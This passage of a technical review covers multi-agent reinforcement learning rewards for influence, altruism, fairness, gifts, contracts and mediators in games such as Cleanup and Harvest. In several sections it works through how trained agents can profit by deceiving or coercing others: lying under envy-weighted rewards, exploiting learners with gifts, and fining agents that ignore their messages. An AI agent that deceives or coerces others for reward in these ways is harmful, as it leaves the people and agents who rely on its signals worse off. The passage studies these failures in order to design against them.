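reward angle = arctan(others' average reward ÷ own reward)

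The angle is 0° if the agent receives everything, 45° if it receives as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it receives nothing. Each agent has a target angle, and its total reward is

own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

where w sets how much the target matters. The calculation smooths rewards over time, since agents rarely earn them at the same moment.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives average collective returns, with equality in brackets, where 1 means all agents earn the same.

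| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

In the uniformly altruistic populations (all at 90°), most agents worked for the group and a few specialised in eating the apples, as Jaques and colleagues had also found. The varied populations with an average of 75° divided their reward much more equally and, in Cleanup, earned over three times as much. McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, but they didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so some of it may come from the more moderate target.

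Populations with a 45° target earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The reward angle depends only on the ratio between rewards, so agents that all earn very little meet the target as well as agents that all earn a lot. An agent can also sometimes reduce its penalty by harming others. If it earns 5 and the others average 10, the angle is about 63°. Cutting the others' average to 5 lowers the angle to 45° and removes the penalty.

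Some formulas called social value orientation avoid this problem. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses the angle to set the weights in a sum of the agent's own outcome and the others' average outcome. At any angle between 0° and 90°, both weights are positive, so reducing the others' rewards always lowers the sum.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal rewards, that economists had developed to explain human behaviour in experiments. With two agents, the reward is

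own reward − α × max(other's total − own total, 0) − β × max(own total − other's total, 0)

Here α is the weight on envy, the penalty for having less, and β is the weight on guilt, the penalty for having more. This α is unrelated to the α in the prosocial formula. The totals are running sums in which older rewards count for less. With more than two agents, each penalty is averaged over all the other agents.

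Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, and envy in Harvest. In Cleanup, guilt gave agents that stayed among the apples a reason to go and clean, since cleaning lets apples grow for everyone else. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent among five could keep the group from stripping the patches by fining agents that ate too fast.

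Hughes and colleagues also used a simplified model to explain why guilt needs so many guilty agents. Suppose a cooperator earns c in the short run and a selfish agent earns d, which is more. If a fraction x of a large group cooperates, the average is d − (d − c)x. With a guilt weight of β on the difference between its own earnings and the average, a selfish agent's reward is

d − β(d − c)x

This falls below c only when βx is greater than 1. With a guilt weight of 2, for example, more than half the group must be cooperating before guilt makes cooperation the better choice. A guilty agent surrounded by selfish ones isn't ahead of anyone, so it feels no guilt. Whenever it does cooperate, the others can exploit its work.

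Envy works with fewer agents because an envious agent changes what the others earn, which also makes envy dangerous to combine with an influence bonus. Suppose an influencer has a reward of 2, and another agent earns 10 if the influencer's signal is true and 0 if it is false. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. With those weights, a true signal reduces the influencer's reward by 5 × (10 − 2) = 40 through envy, while a false one reduces it by 0.05 × (2 − 0) = 0.1 through guilt. The influencer is better off by 39.9 if it lies, even before any influence bonus.

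The Take apples test by Hughes and colleagues shows that trained agents act on this incentive. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one of which started with twice as many. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed the remaining apples from the richer one, but gained no apples by doing so. Agents without inequity aversion left the button alone, while envious agents pressed it. In related games, the richer agent could press a button to give apples away or add some to the other room. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than ordinary agents, even when giving reduced their own supply.

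Envious agents also wasted reward in Harvest, where they ate more apples than ordinary groups but lost much of the benefit to fines. Policing may still benefit the group overall, as it did there. But a designer who wants to prevent harmful influence should use the guilt term without the envy term. Even guilt doesn't protect an agent that is still better off than the influencer after being harmed.

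Equal totals can also be the wrong target. An agent that starts with access to fewer apples may be unable to earn as much as the rest, however considerately they behave. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines this problem and compares its approach with inequity aversion and social value orientation in games where the agents' situations differ. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* points out that a running total can also mislead because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, although apples will soon grow for it. The paper proposes adding an estimate of what the agent will earn next. In a game where some agents must give up reward to let others out of a room, keeping a record of who had earned more in earlier episodes also spread that job among the agents.

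### Altruism and fairness in one formula

A concern for equality need not reward harm to the better-off. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism and fairness in a formula from economics. (They posted the paper online in July 2026, but in the format of a 2022 conference.) For two agents with positive returns, it is

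utility = [α × (own return)^ρ + (1 − α) × (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α now measures selfishness, and ρ controls fairness. The formula is an ordinary weighted sum at ρ = 1, and gives more weight to equality as ρ falls. (The paper describes ρ = 0 as the point where inequality stops mattering, but this doesn't fit the formula.)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the utility is 10 if both agents earn 10. If one earns 4 and the other 16, the total is the same but the utility falls to 9. Cutting the richer agent's return from 16 to 4 makes them equal again but lowers the utility to 4. As long as both agents have some weight, raising either one's return raises the utility, so the formula favours equality without rewarding an agent for lowering another's return.

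Wei and colleagues tested the formula with two agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time. They used ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, which weights the other agent's reward more than twice as heavily as the agent's own. Over ten runs, the new agents earned a combined 0.31 per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish agents, 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.18 for agents that each received the average of the two rewards. Both of the new agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs, while agents that shared the average reward always settled into one cleaner and one eater.

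They then varied the two settings separately. Less selfishness led to more cleaning, but at very low values of α both the rewards and the work became very unequal. Lowering ρ made both more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning. The new agents also did best in Harvest, with 0.72 per step compared with 0.58 for agents that shared the average reward, but that comparison used only one random seed. The method differs from inequity aversion in several ways, including its use of future returns instead of past rewards, so the main comparisons don't show how much the fairness formula contributed. None of these agents received a bonus for influence.

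### Guilt about one's own choices

In inequity aversion, guilt depends on who has more, not on who caused the difference. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) instead penalises an agent when its own choice turns out badly for its partner, which is closer to what we need for restricting harmful influence.

Two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff for both and a lottery with a high and a low prize, which each agent draws separately. If the agent making the choice takes the lottery, its reward is

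own payoff − w × max(average prize − partner's payoff, 0)

divided by a constant. There is no penalty for a safe choice.

Mehta and Shah took the weight w from human data instead of choosing it by hand. In an earlier brain-imaging study, 40 people had played a similar game and repeatedly rated their happiness. The weight is how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. The estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt effect (p = 0.44). The calculation used only the choices and ratings, not the brain images.

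| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 |

People in the original study chose the safe option 48 per cent of the time when a partner was affected, so the fitted weight came closest to human behaviour. But Mehta and Shah trained each version with only one random seed, so the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 may be due to chance. The selfish agents had the highest total return. Part of that advantage may come from how returns were calculated, since the paper's explanation suggests that the totals include the guilt penalties.

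The penalty can also make the partner worse off. Suppose the safe payoff is 10 and the lottery pays 30 or 0, for an average of 15, which is better for the partner. Half the time the lottery pays 15 less than its average, so the expected guilt penalty is 1.118 × 7.5, or about 8.4. The lottery is then worth only about 6.6 to the agent making the choice, so the agent takes the safe payoff. The formula penalises bad results from a risky choice but gives no credit for good ones, so it discourages some influence that would be beneficial on average.

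### Whether the influence bonus still helps

Once an agent's reward includes other agents' welfare, the designer no longer needs the influence bonus to measure success. If the designer's goal is for the agent to maximise its own return plus b times another's, and the agent can find the best policy for that goal, rewarding influence as well can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. The only reason to keep the bonus is therefore that it might help agents learn.

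The existing experiments compare the influence bonus with welfare terms but don't combine the two. Jaques and colleagues compared three versions of their bonus with the best earlier scores, which came from the inequity-averse agents.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
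| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Each version of influence beat inequity aversion in one game and lost to it in the other. But these are collective scores from separately trained groups, so they don't show whether adding an influence bonus would increase an inequity-averse group's score.

An influence bonus could help early in training by drawing the learning agent's attention to actions that matter to other agents. A share of another agent's reward gives no feedback until that agent receives something, and a welfare term based on that agent's value is unreliable until training has produced a reasonable estimate of it.

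The gap may be smaller than it looks, because welfare terms can also provide early feedback. Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion worked largely by immediately penalising agents for behaviour whose harm came later. When they delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. An influence bonus would be most useful where neither reward nor inequality changes until several agents have coordinated.

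If influence is mainly an aid to exploration, the designer could gradually reduce k to zero during training. In the apple example with b at 0.3, lying stops being worthwhile for the influencer once k falls below 1.5. The influencer then stays silent, because sending the true signal still loses it more reward than it gains. If sending the true signal involved no such loss, it would score 3.5 at the start and 1.5 after the bonus had gone, so the influencer would have a reason to keep sending it. Fading out the bonus removes the reward for harmful influence and keeps any helpful influence that the welfare term can sustain by itself.

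Whether this schedule works probably depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, two agents that have learned to hunt together have no reason to stop when the bonus disappears, but in the prisoner's dilemma, each can gain by defecting as soon as nothing rewards cooperation. Zhou, Hong and Kao's Reciprocators similarly began to exploit their partner when their reciprocal reward faded. A welfare term would have to be strong enough to sustain cooperation on its own, and agents might also keep harmful habits they learned while the bonus was high. Jaques and colleagues did not test any of this, since they gradually raised the influence weight during training and did not lower it afterwards.

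No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of adding a separate welfare term to the original influence bonus. The closest is PIMAEX, which combines that bonus with signed value influence, but its test did not separate their effects. A direct test would train agents with the influence bonus alone, a welfare term alone, both together, and both with the influence bonus fading out. It would need a game in which an agent can gain reward by misleading another, and it would have to report the misled agent's reward as well as the group's total.

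## Influence that the other agent can refuse

The gain condition and the welfare term both put an estimate of the other agent's welfare into the influencer's reward. A designer can avoid this by letting the influenced agent decide whether to accept the influence. That agent might be able to ignore a message, turn down a deal or veto an agreement. The influence it accepts should then leave it no worse off, provided it refuses whenever it expects to lose by accepting. The influencer needs no access to the other agent's rewards or critic. The designer can keep the original influence bonus but give it only for influence that the other agent can refuse.

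In the test with the trapped agent, this rule would reward only opening the box. Opening it gives the trapped agent a new option, which it can refuse by staying inside. A free agent has no way to refuse when another agent shuts it in or eats the apples it was heading for.

### Messages that agents can ignore

In their second experiment, Jaques and colleagues applied the bonus to messages. Each of five agents sent one symbol per step, which the others saw at the next step. Each agent had one policy that chose its movements and learned only from extrinsic reward, and another that chose its symbols and could also earn the influence bonus.

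Jaques and colleagues argued that influence through messages could not be uncooperative in the way that influence through actions could. A listener can ignore a message. Its movement policy earns no bonus, so it has a reason to act on the message only if doing so helps it collect more reward. The speaker must therefore send useful messages to gain influence.

They compared these groups with groups that had the same channel but no bonus. The groups with the bonus learned faster and earned significantly more reward for most of training in both Cleanup and Harvest. Their symbols also corresponded more consistently to what the speaker was doing. Symbols were almost unrelated to the listener's next action in groups without the bonus and strongly related in groups with it, but only at moments of high influence. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. Jaques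 and colleagues concluded that listeners responded only when a message was worth following.

Agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more extrinsic reward. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Differences in openness to influence statistically accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12 per cent in Harvest.

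This doesn't show that listening caused the higher reward. The training settings differed between runs, and a learning rate that helps an agent learn to find apples probably also helps it learn to respond to messages. An agent that is already good at collecting apples may also have more use for information about them. A more direct test would replace the messages with random symbols after training and measure how much reward each listener lost.

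The best setting in Cleanup also reduced the incentive to lie. It gave extrinsic reward no weight in training the message policy, so training did not reward a speaker for lies that brought it more apples. In Harvest, the best setting did include extrinsic reward.

Jaques and colleagues limited their argument to agents that interact repeatedly, since a listener needs time to learn to ignore a liar. But an influencer can still lie often when interaction is repeated. In the apple example, guessing earns the listener 5 on average. Following a signal that is true with probability q earns it 10q, so the listener does best to follow any signal that is true more than half the time. Suppose the influencer takes the apple whenever it lies. If it tells the truth 51 per cent of the time, the listener still does better by following the signal, earning 5.1 instead of 5. The influencer gets 49 per cent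 of the apples and, if it signals left and right equally often, the full influence bonus.

Without a bonus, the freedom to ignore messages can also prevent useful communication from developing. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of items. Neither agent knew what the items were worth to the other. They took turns making proposals, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest one. In one version, the agents couldn't see each other's proposals and could only exchange non-binding strings of symbols, which economists call cheap talk.

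Selfish agents achieved 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward with cheap talk and 77 per cent with no communication. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Agents that each received the sum of both rewards achieved 99 per cent with cheap talk and 95 per cent without it. Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar later. These selfish agents also lacked a reason to send messages worth following, which the influence bonus gave speakers in the experiment by Jaques and colleagues.

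### When good evidence brings no gain

A listener may understand exactly what the speaker is doing and still gain nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the result truthfully.

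With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge loses nothing by convicting, and the example assumes that she does. She convicts 60 defendants, though she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

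| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0 bits |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 | 0.97 bits |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 100 | 0.88 bits |

The last column applies the influence formula to the judge's verdicts. An influence bonus would reward the prosecutor more for evidence that leaves the judge no better off than for evidence that makes every verdict correct, because the formula depends only on how much the verdict varies with the evidence. That variation is greatest when the judge convicts half the defendants.

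The judge's freedom protects her from an expected loss. She can acquit whatever the evidence, and acquitting everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time, so choosing the better verdict in each case can't bring her average below that. But if an incriminating result gave her a clear reason to convict, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent defendants without changing her verdict. He could keep doing this until she was right no more often than if she acquitted everyone.

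Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern when a firm chooses what kind of trial to offer a potential customer. The best trial for the firm separates people who are sure the product is not for them from people who are just positive enough about it to buy. On average, the buyers gain nothing compared with not buying. A listener with another source of information can do better. The judge's verdicts would improve if she could learn even a little more after an incriminating result.

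The guarantee covers only the judge. The prosecutor's influence harms the 30 innocent defendants whom the judge convicts, and they cannot refuse it.

### When listening causes a loss

The guarantee holds only if the judge starts with accurate beliefs, knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, receives its result unaltered and draws the correct conclusion from it. Her payoff must also depend only on her verdict and the facts.

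The example further assumes that convicting an innocent person is no worse than acquitting a guilty one. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can still benefit when the judge is extremely averse to losses from wrongful conviction, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion. Suppose a wrongful conviction is three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The judge then convicts only if guilt is at least 75 per cent likely, so she would acquit everyone if the prosecutor used the original investigation. He can instead incriminate 10 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones and get 40 convictions. The judge is again no better off than without evidence.

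A naive judge has less protection. If she treated every incriminating result as proof of guilt, the prosecutor could choose an investigation that incriminated everyone. She would then be right only 30 per cent of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that limited rationality may explain cases where persuasion systematically harms its audience.

Learning agents are often naive in this way, because they learn what a signal means from past experience. An influencer could send true signals until the other agent reliably followed them, then start sending false ones. The other agent would keep losing until its policy adapted, which would never happen if its training had ended.

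When several agents affect one another, they can all end up worse off by responding rationally to a message. Suppose an influencer tells two agents about a hidden patch of apples that also seeds the rest of the field. If both stay away, each earns 4. If one goes, it earns 6 and the other earns 2. If both go, they strip the patch and earn 3 each. Each agent does better by going, whatever the other does, so both go and earn 3 instead of 4. Being free to ignore the message doesn't prevent this loss, because neither agent can stop the other from using it.

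Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their method to some cases with several listeners. They note that it is hard to extend to cases where the listeners care about one another's actions and the speaker can message each one privately, because each listener's choice then also depends on what it thinks the others have heard.

### Paying for a change in behaviour

An influencer can also offer the other agent something in return. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes persuasion, which works through information, from incentives, which change how much an agent prefers one action to another. Among learning agents, an incentive can be a gift of reward. The methods in the rest of this section use voluntary gifts or agreements without an influence bonus, so they test whether these produce cooperation but not whether these would keep a bonus from rewarding harmful influence.

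Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) that learns which actions to pay for. After the agents play an episode, each recipient updates its policy using its extrinsic reward plus the gifts it received. The agents then play again with the updated policies, and LIO adjusts its gifts to increase

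own extrinsic return in the new episode − α × gifts given in the first episode

where the designer chooses the cost weight α. To make the adjustment, LIO calculates how a slightly larger gift would have changed the recipient's update, and how that change would have affected LIO's own return. An ordinary agent with an extra "give reward" action struggles to learn this, because the benefit appears only after the recipient has changed its behaviour, often many episodes later.

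In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only while enough other agents hold a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever, and for any movement while the door is shut. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Over 20 runs, groups of LIO agents came close to these totals, while ordinary selfish agents had negative totals. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward.

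Agents can also use gifts to exploit others, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two LIO agents learned to stay silent, which was best for them jointly. But when Yang and colleagues paired LIO with an ordinary learner, LIO rewarded the learner for staying silent while confessing itself. The learner's extrinsic reward in that outcome is −3, compared with −2 if both confess.

The gift has to be worth more than 1 to make silence worthwhile for the learner. If the learner can use the gift like any other reward, the gift compensates it for the loss. But if the gift is only a number that the training program adds, LIO has trained the learner to do worse at its own task.

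A recipient can't refuse a gift, though it can decline to do what the gift rewards. Its learning algorithm responds to total reward, so each gift affects what it learns to do. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept some incentives and reject others, depending on how the giver behaves. They leave open how to prevent an agent from using incentives to exploit others. LIO's gifts are never negative, so an LIO agent can't use them to fine an agent that refuses to cooperate.

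### Gifts that depend on being helped

LIO's gifts do not come out of its own reward. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, introduced an alternative called LASE, in which each agent gives away part of the reward it has earned. The total reward of the group therefore stays the same. With n agents, the share that an agent gives to another is

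value influence of the other agent on the giver ÷ [(n − 1) × (best value − worst value)]

The best and worst values are the highest and lowest returns the giver could expect from the other agent's possible actions. If the result is negative, the gift is zero.

Suppose one of two agents, the giver, expects a return of 10 if the other agent cleans the river and 2 if it does not. If the giver considers both equally likely, its average expected return is 6. When the other agent cleans, its share of the giver's reward is (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 2), or half. If the giver had been certain that the other agent would clean, the share would be zero, so with perfect predictions a reliably helpful agent would receive nothing. The agents still made substantial gifts late in training, perhaps because they predicted one another imperfectly.

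Kong and colleagues call this empathy, but the formula measures how much the recipient helps the giver, not how well the recipient is doing. An agent that is badly off and unable to help therefore receives nothing.

Kong and colleagues tested LASE in Coins, Cleanup and grid versions of the Stag Hunt and a snowdrift game. In the Stag Hunt, groups came close to the maximum total reward of 20. In the snowdrift game, every agent benefits when a drift is cleared, but only the agent that clears it loses some reward for doing so. Groups there came close to the maximum of 120. Agents with the original influence bonus hardly improved the total in Coins or Cleanup.

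In one Cleanup run with four LASE agents, a single agent did all the cleaning and earned no extrinsic reward. The others gave it most of their gifts, which narrowed the reward gap. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the LASE group scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained to maximise the group's total. Those agents earned more overall, but two of the four got nothing.

When Kong and colleagues placed a LASE agent with three scripted agents, it gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that always went for apples. When placed with three ordinary learners, it induced one of them to clean. An agent trained to maximise the group's total achieved a similar result by doing all the cleaning itself, but it earned nothing.

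LASE agents can't refuse gifts either. Kong and colleagues leave the effect of allowing refusal for future work.

### Contracts that any agent can veto

A giver can stop giving once it has what it wanted, so gifts offer the recipient little security. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents can agree on transfers of reward in advance. One agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward agents will transfer to one another in each situation, and the transfers sum to zero. If any agent rejects the contract, they all play the original game. If they all accept, each can still take any action, but the training program makes the transfers automatically.

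In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the contract might require an agent that confesses to transfer 1.5 units of reward to one that stays silent. An agent's rewards are then as follows, with the original rewards in brackets.

| | Other agent stays silent | Other agent confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent | −1 (−1) | −1.5 (−3) |
| Agent confesses | −1.5 (0) | −2 (−2) |

With the contract, staying silent is better whatever the other agent does. Without it, both selfish agents confess and earn −2. Even a selfish agent therefore gains by accepting the contract.

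Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which every agent can see the full situation. If the agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every stable outcome maximises their total reward. An outcome is stable if, from any point in the game onwards, no agent could do better by being the only one to change its policy.

The proof also shows who gains. Every other agent will accept a contract that gives it as much as it would get by refusing, so the proposer can obtain

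highest possible total − what the other agents would get by refusing

In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total is −2 and the other agent would get −2 by refusing, so the proposer can get 0. It could add a signing fee of 1 to the contract above, which would leave the other agent with −1 − 1 = −2. Like the judge, the agent that accepts neither loses nor gains. Christoffersen and colleagues consider this acceptable for a fleet of robots coordinating on where to go, but clearly unfair in other settings.

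The researchers developed a training method called MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning) and planned tests with two, four and eight agents. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, a game of contributions to a common fund, Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game. In complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest, given the same amount of training, MOCA performed close to or better than a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise total reward. Standard learning methods with contracts also came close to the best total in several games. The total can be high even if the proposer keeps the entire gain, so these results alone don't show that contracts benefited every agent that accepted one.

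### Mediators that agents can leave

A contract leaves each agent in control of its own actions, but an agent can also let a mediator act for it. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the mediator is a learning agent. Every k steps, each agent chooses whether to commit to the mediator or play independently for the next k steps. The mediator's reward is the sum of the rewards of the agents that have committed. The mediator may also observe more than the agents can, which gives them another reason to commit.

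A mediator that acts for the agents who choose to join it can make cooperation safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both agents join, the mediator maximises their total reward by having both stay silent. If only one joins, the mediator maximises that agent's reward by confessing for it. An agent that joins therefore doesn't risk staying silent while the other confesses.

With more agents or a more complex game, maximising the sum may mean sacrificing a member. In Cleanup, a mediator might have one agent clean continuously while the others eat. If the cleaner could earn more on its own, it has a reason to leave at the next opportunity, which gives the mediator a reason to treat it better. A larger k makes plans more dependable, but the cleaner must wait longer to leave.

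An agent that declines a mediator also has less protection than one that vetoes a contract. A veto returns every agent to the original game, but an agent that declines a mediator may face a coalition of all the others. If the coalition takes most of the apples, that agent may be worse off than if the mediator had never existed, so it might join only to avoid that loss.

| Form of influence | What the influenced agent can refuse | What follows if it refuses |
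|---|---|---|
| Message | To act on it | It relies on its own information |
| LIO or LASE gift | To do what earns the gift, but not the gift itself | It may receive less |
| Contract | The whole contract | All agents play the original game |
| Mediator | To join for the next k steps | It plays independently, perhaps against a coalition |

### What makes refusal meaningful

An agent's acceptance of an offer shows only that the agent expected to do at least as well by accepting as by refusing. The agent may be wrong, or refusing may be so bad that almost any offer looks better.

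A learning agent judges an offer by estimating from experience what will happen if it accepts, so its estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar offers. An influencer that tries many different offers is likely to find some that the other agent overvalues. Suppose each of ten contracts would leave the other agent worse off by 1 than refusing would, but the agent overestimates the value of five of them by 2 and underestimates the rest by 2. It accepts the five it overestimates and loses 1 on each. Short trial periods would limit such losses and let the agent correct its estimates. Acceptance is also weak evidence of benefit if the influencer has first changed what the other agent values.

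An agent may understand an offer and still have no acceptable alternative. In the negotiation game, both agents received nothing if they failed to agree before the last turn. When Cao and colleagues fixed the limit at ten turns, one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other was "compelled to accept", since even an offer worth 1 out of a possible 100 was better than nothing. They removed this advantage by varying the limit unpredictably between four and ten turns, so that an agent that waited too long risked getting nothing too.

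A designer can also directly improve what an agent gets by refusing. If an agent in the prisoner's dilemma were guaranteed −1.5 after refusing a contract, instead of the current −2, the proposer would have to leave it with at least −1.5. The influenced agent would get a better deal without the designer having to change the influencer's reward or estimate welfare. This approach is very effective because, under the contract theorem, accepting agents get exactly what they would have got by refusing.

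Finally, refusal must not bring a penalty. In Cleanup, an influencer could send a symbol meaning "clean the river" and use its beam to fine any agent that ignored it. Each fine lowers the other agent's reward by 50, so that agent would soon learn to obey. Its movement policy would still depend only on extrinsic reward, and following the message would still raise that reward, as Jaques and colleagues' argument requires. But the agent might be much worse off than if it had never met the influencer. Their argument covers the message but not what the speaker might do to an agent that ignores it.

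Reciprocators could create a similar problem. If an agent's refusal lowers a Reciprocator's value, the Reciprocator may receive a reward for retaliating. To prevent this, a designer could disable the beam or withhold the influence bonus whenever an agent does worse after refusing than it would have done with no offer. Otherwise, an influencer could threaten to make refusing worse for the other agent and then earn a bonus when that agent gives in.

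## Benefit compared with what?

Whether one agent benefits another depends on the alternative used for comparison, and the proposals above don't all use the same one. Value influence compares the influencer's action with its own average behaviour, while the right to veto a contract protects what an agent would earn in the original game. A designer could also compare the action with doing nothing at that step, with a world in which the influencer was never present, or with what the other agent could fairly expect.

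If the bonus subtracts losses as well as adding gains, a fixed baseline doesn't affect the influencer's choices. The baseline matters when the bonus ignores losses, or when the influencer can shift the baseline through its own behaviour. The examples below therefore compare the signed bonus with a gains-only bonus, which equals the value influence when that is positive and zero when it is negative. The gain condition also ignores losses, but its reward is measured in bits of influence. The figures in the door, threat and rescue examples are illustrative calculations, not results from experiments or from the papers discussed.

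### The influencer's own average

Suppose a door is worth 10 to the other agent when open and 0 when shut. It starts shut, and the influencer opens it with probability q. The other agent's average value is then 10q, so opening the door has a value influence of 10 − 10q and leaving it shut has −10q. The signed bonus again averages zero, while the gains-only bonus averages

q × (10 − 10q) = 10q(1 − q)

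| How often the influencer opens the door | Other agent's average value | Average gains-only bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

The gains-only bonus peaks at 2.5, when the influencer opens the door half the time. A perfectly reliable helper earns nothing.

In training, however, the baseline usually stays fixed for a while. Wang and colleagues, for example, updated the functions behind their baseline only periodically and ignored the effect of the policy on them in between. Suppose the program does the same here, the bonus has a weight of 0.5, and opening the door costs the influencer 2. With the gains-only bonus, leaving the door shut scores 0 and opening it scores

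0.5 × (10 − 10q) − 2 = 3 − 5q

The incentive to open the door disappears at q = 0.6. Above that, opening scores less than leaving the door shut, so training pushes q back down. The other agent ends up with an average of about 6, even though the door could always be open. To get the door open 90 per cent of the time, the designer would have to raise the weight to 2. Getting it open 99 per cent of the time would take a weight of 20.

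With the signed bonus, the baseline cancels out, and opening the door scores 3 more than leaving it shut however reliable the influencer becomes.

Using the influencer's own average as the baseline hides habitual harm as well as habitual help. If the influencer finds the door open and always shuts it, the other agent's average value is 0, and shutting the door has a value influence of 0. If it leaves the door open once, it gets credit for a benefit of 10. Zhou and colleagues guarded against a related problem by training their Reciprocators' baseline on several past episodes. If they had used only the latest episode, another agent that turned hostile could soon have made its hostility part of the baseline. Using several episodes delays this but doesn't prevent it.

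### Doing nothing at this step

Comparing each action with doing nothing solves the problem of the reliable helper. Opening a shut door is then always worth 10 to the other agent, so with the same weight and cost, the influencer scores 3 whatever the value of q.

However, the gains-only bonus has the same fault as the gain condition, because it rewards an influencer that keeps shutting the door and reopening it. Each cycle earns the influencer 10, but would earn zero if the bonus also subtracted losses.

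Penalizing the influencer for losses also removes most of the difference between two baselines, doing nothing at each step and doing nothing from the start. If the value estimates assume that the influencer will do nothing from that point on, the bonuses and penalties for all the steps add up to a single comparison with doing nothing from the start.

A designer must also decide how much to penalize an agent for harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm an action does to a person as the amount by which they would have been better off under a chosen default action, or zero if they would not have been better off. Benefit is the amount by which the action leaves them better off than the default would have, or zero if it does not. The paper proves that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the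 default, where utility measures how well off the person is. The signed bonus corresponds to this difference, and the gains-only bonus corresponds to the benefit alone.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 of 100 patients survive.

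| | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment but would have recovered | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Second treatment | 40 | 10 | 30 |

A signed bonus would be the same for both treatments, and a gains-only bonus that counted each patient separately would be higher for the second. The first treatment, which Richens and colleagues expect doctors to choose, scores higher only if there is an extra penalty for harm. Such a penalty may reduce the benefit only slightly. In their model of an antipsychotic drug, fitted to clinical trial data, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent.

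But the extra penalty is hard to apply to learning agents. A critic predicts average returns, so it would also rate the two treatments equally. Telling them apart requires a causal model of what would have happened to the same patient under the default. Richens and colleagues focus on one agent making one decision, where such a model is easiest to build.

### Baselines for side effects

Researchers who study side effects have compared several of these baselines in experiments. A side effect is an unnecessary change that an agent makes while doing its task, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage such changes with the reward

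task reward − β × distance from the baseline situation

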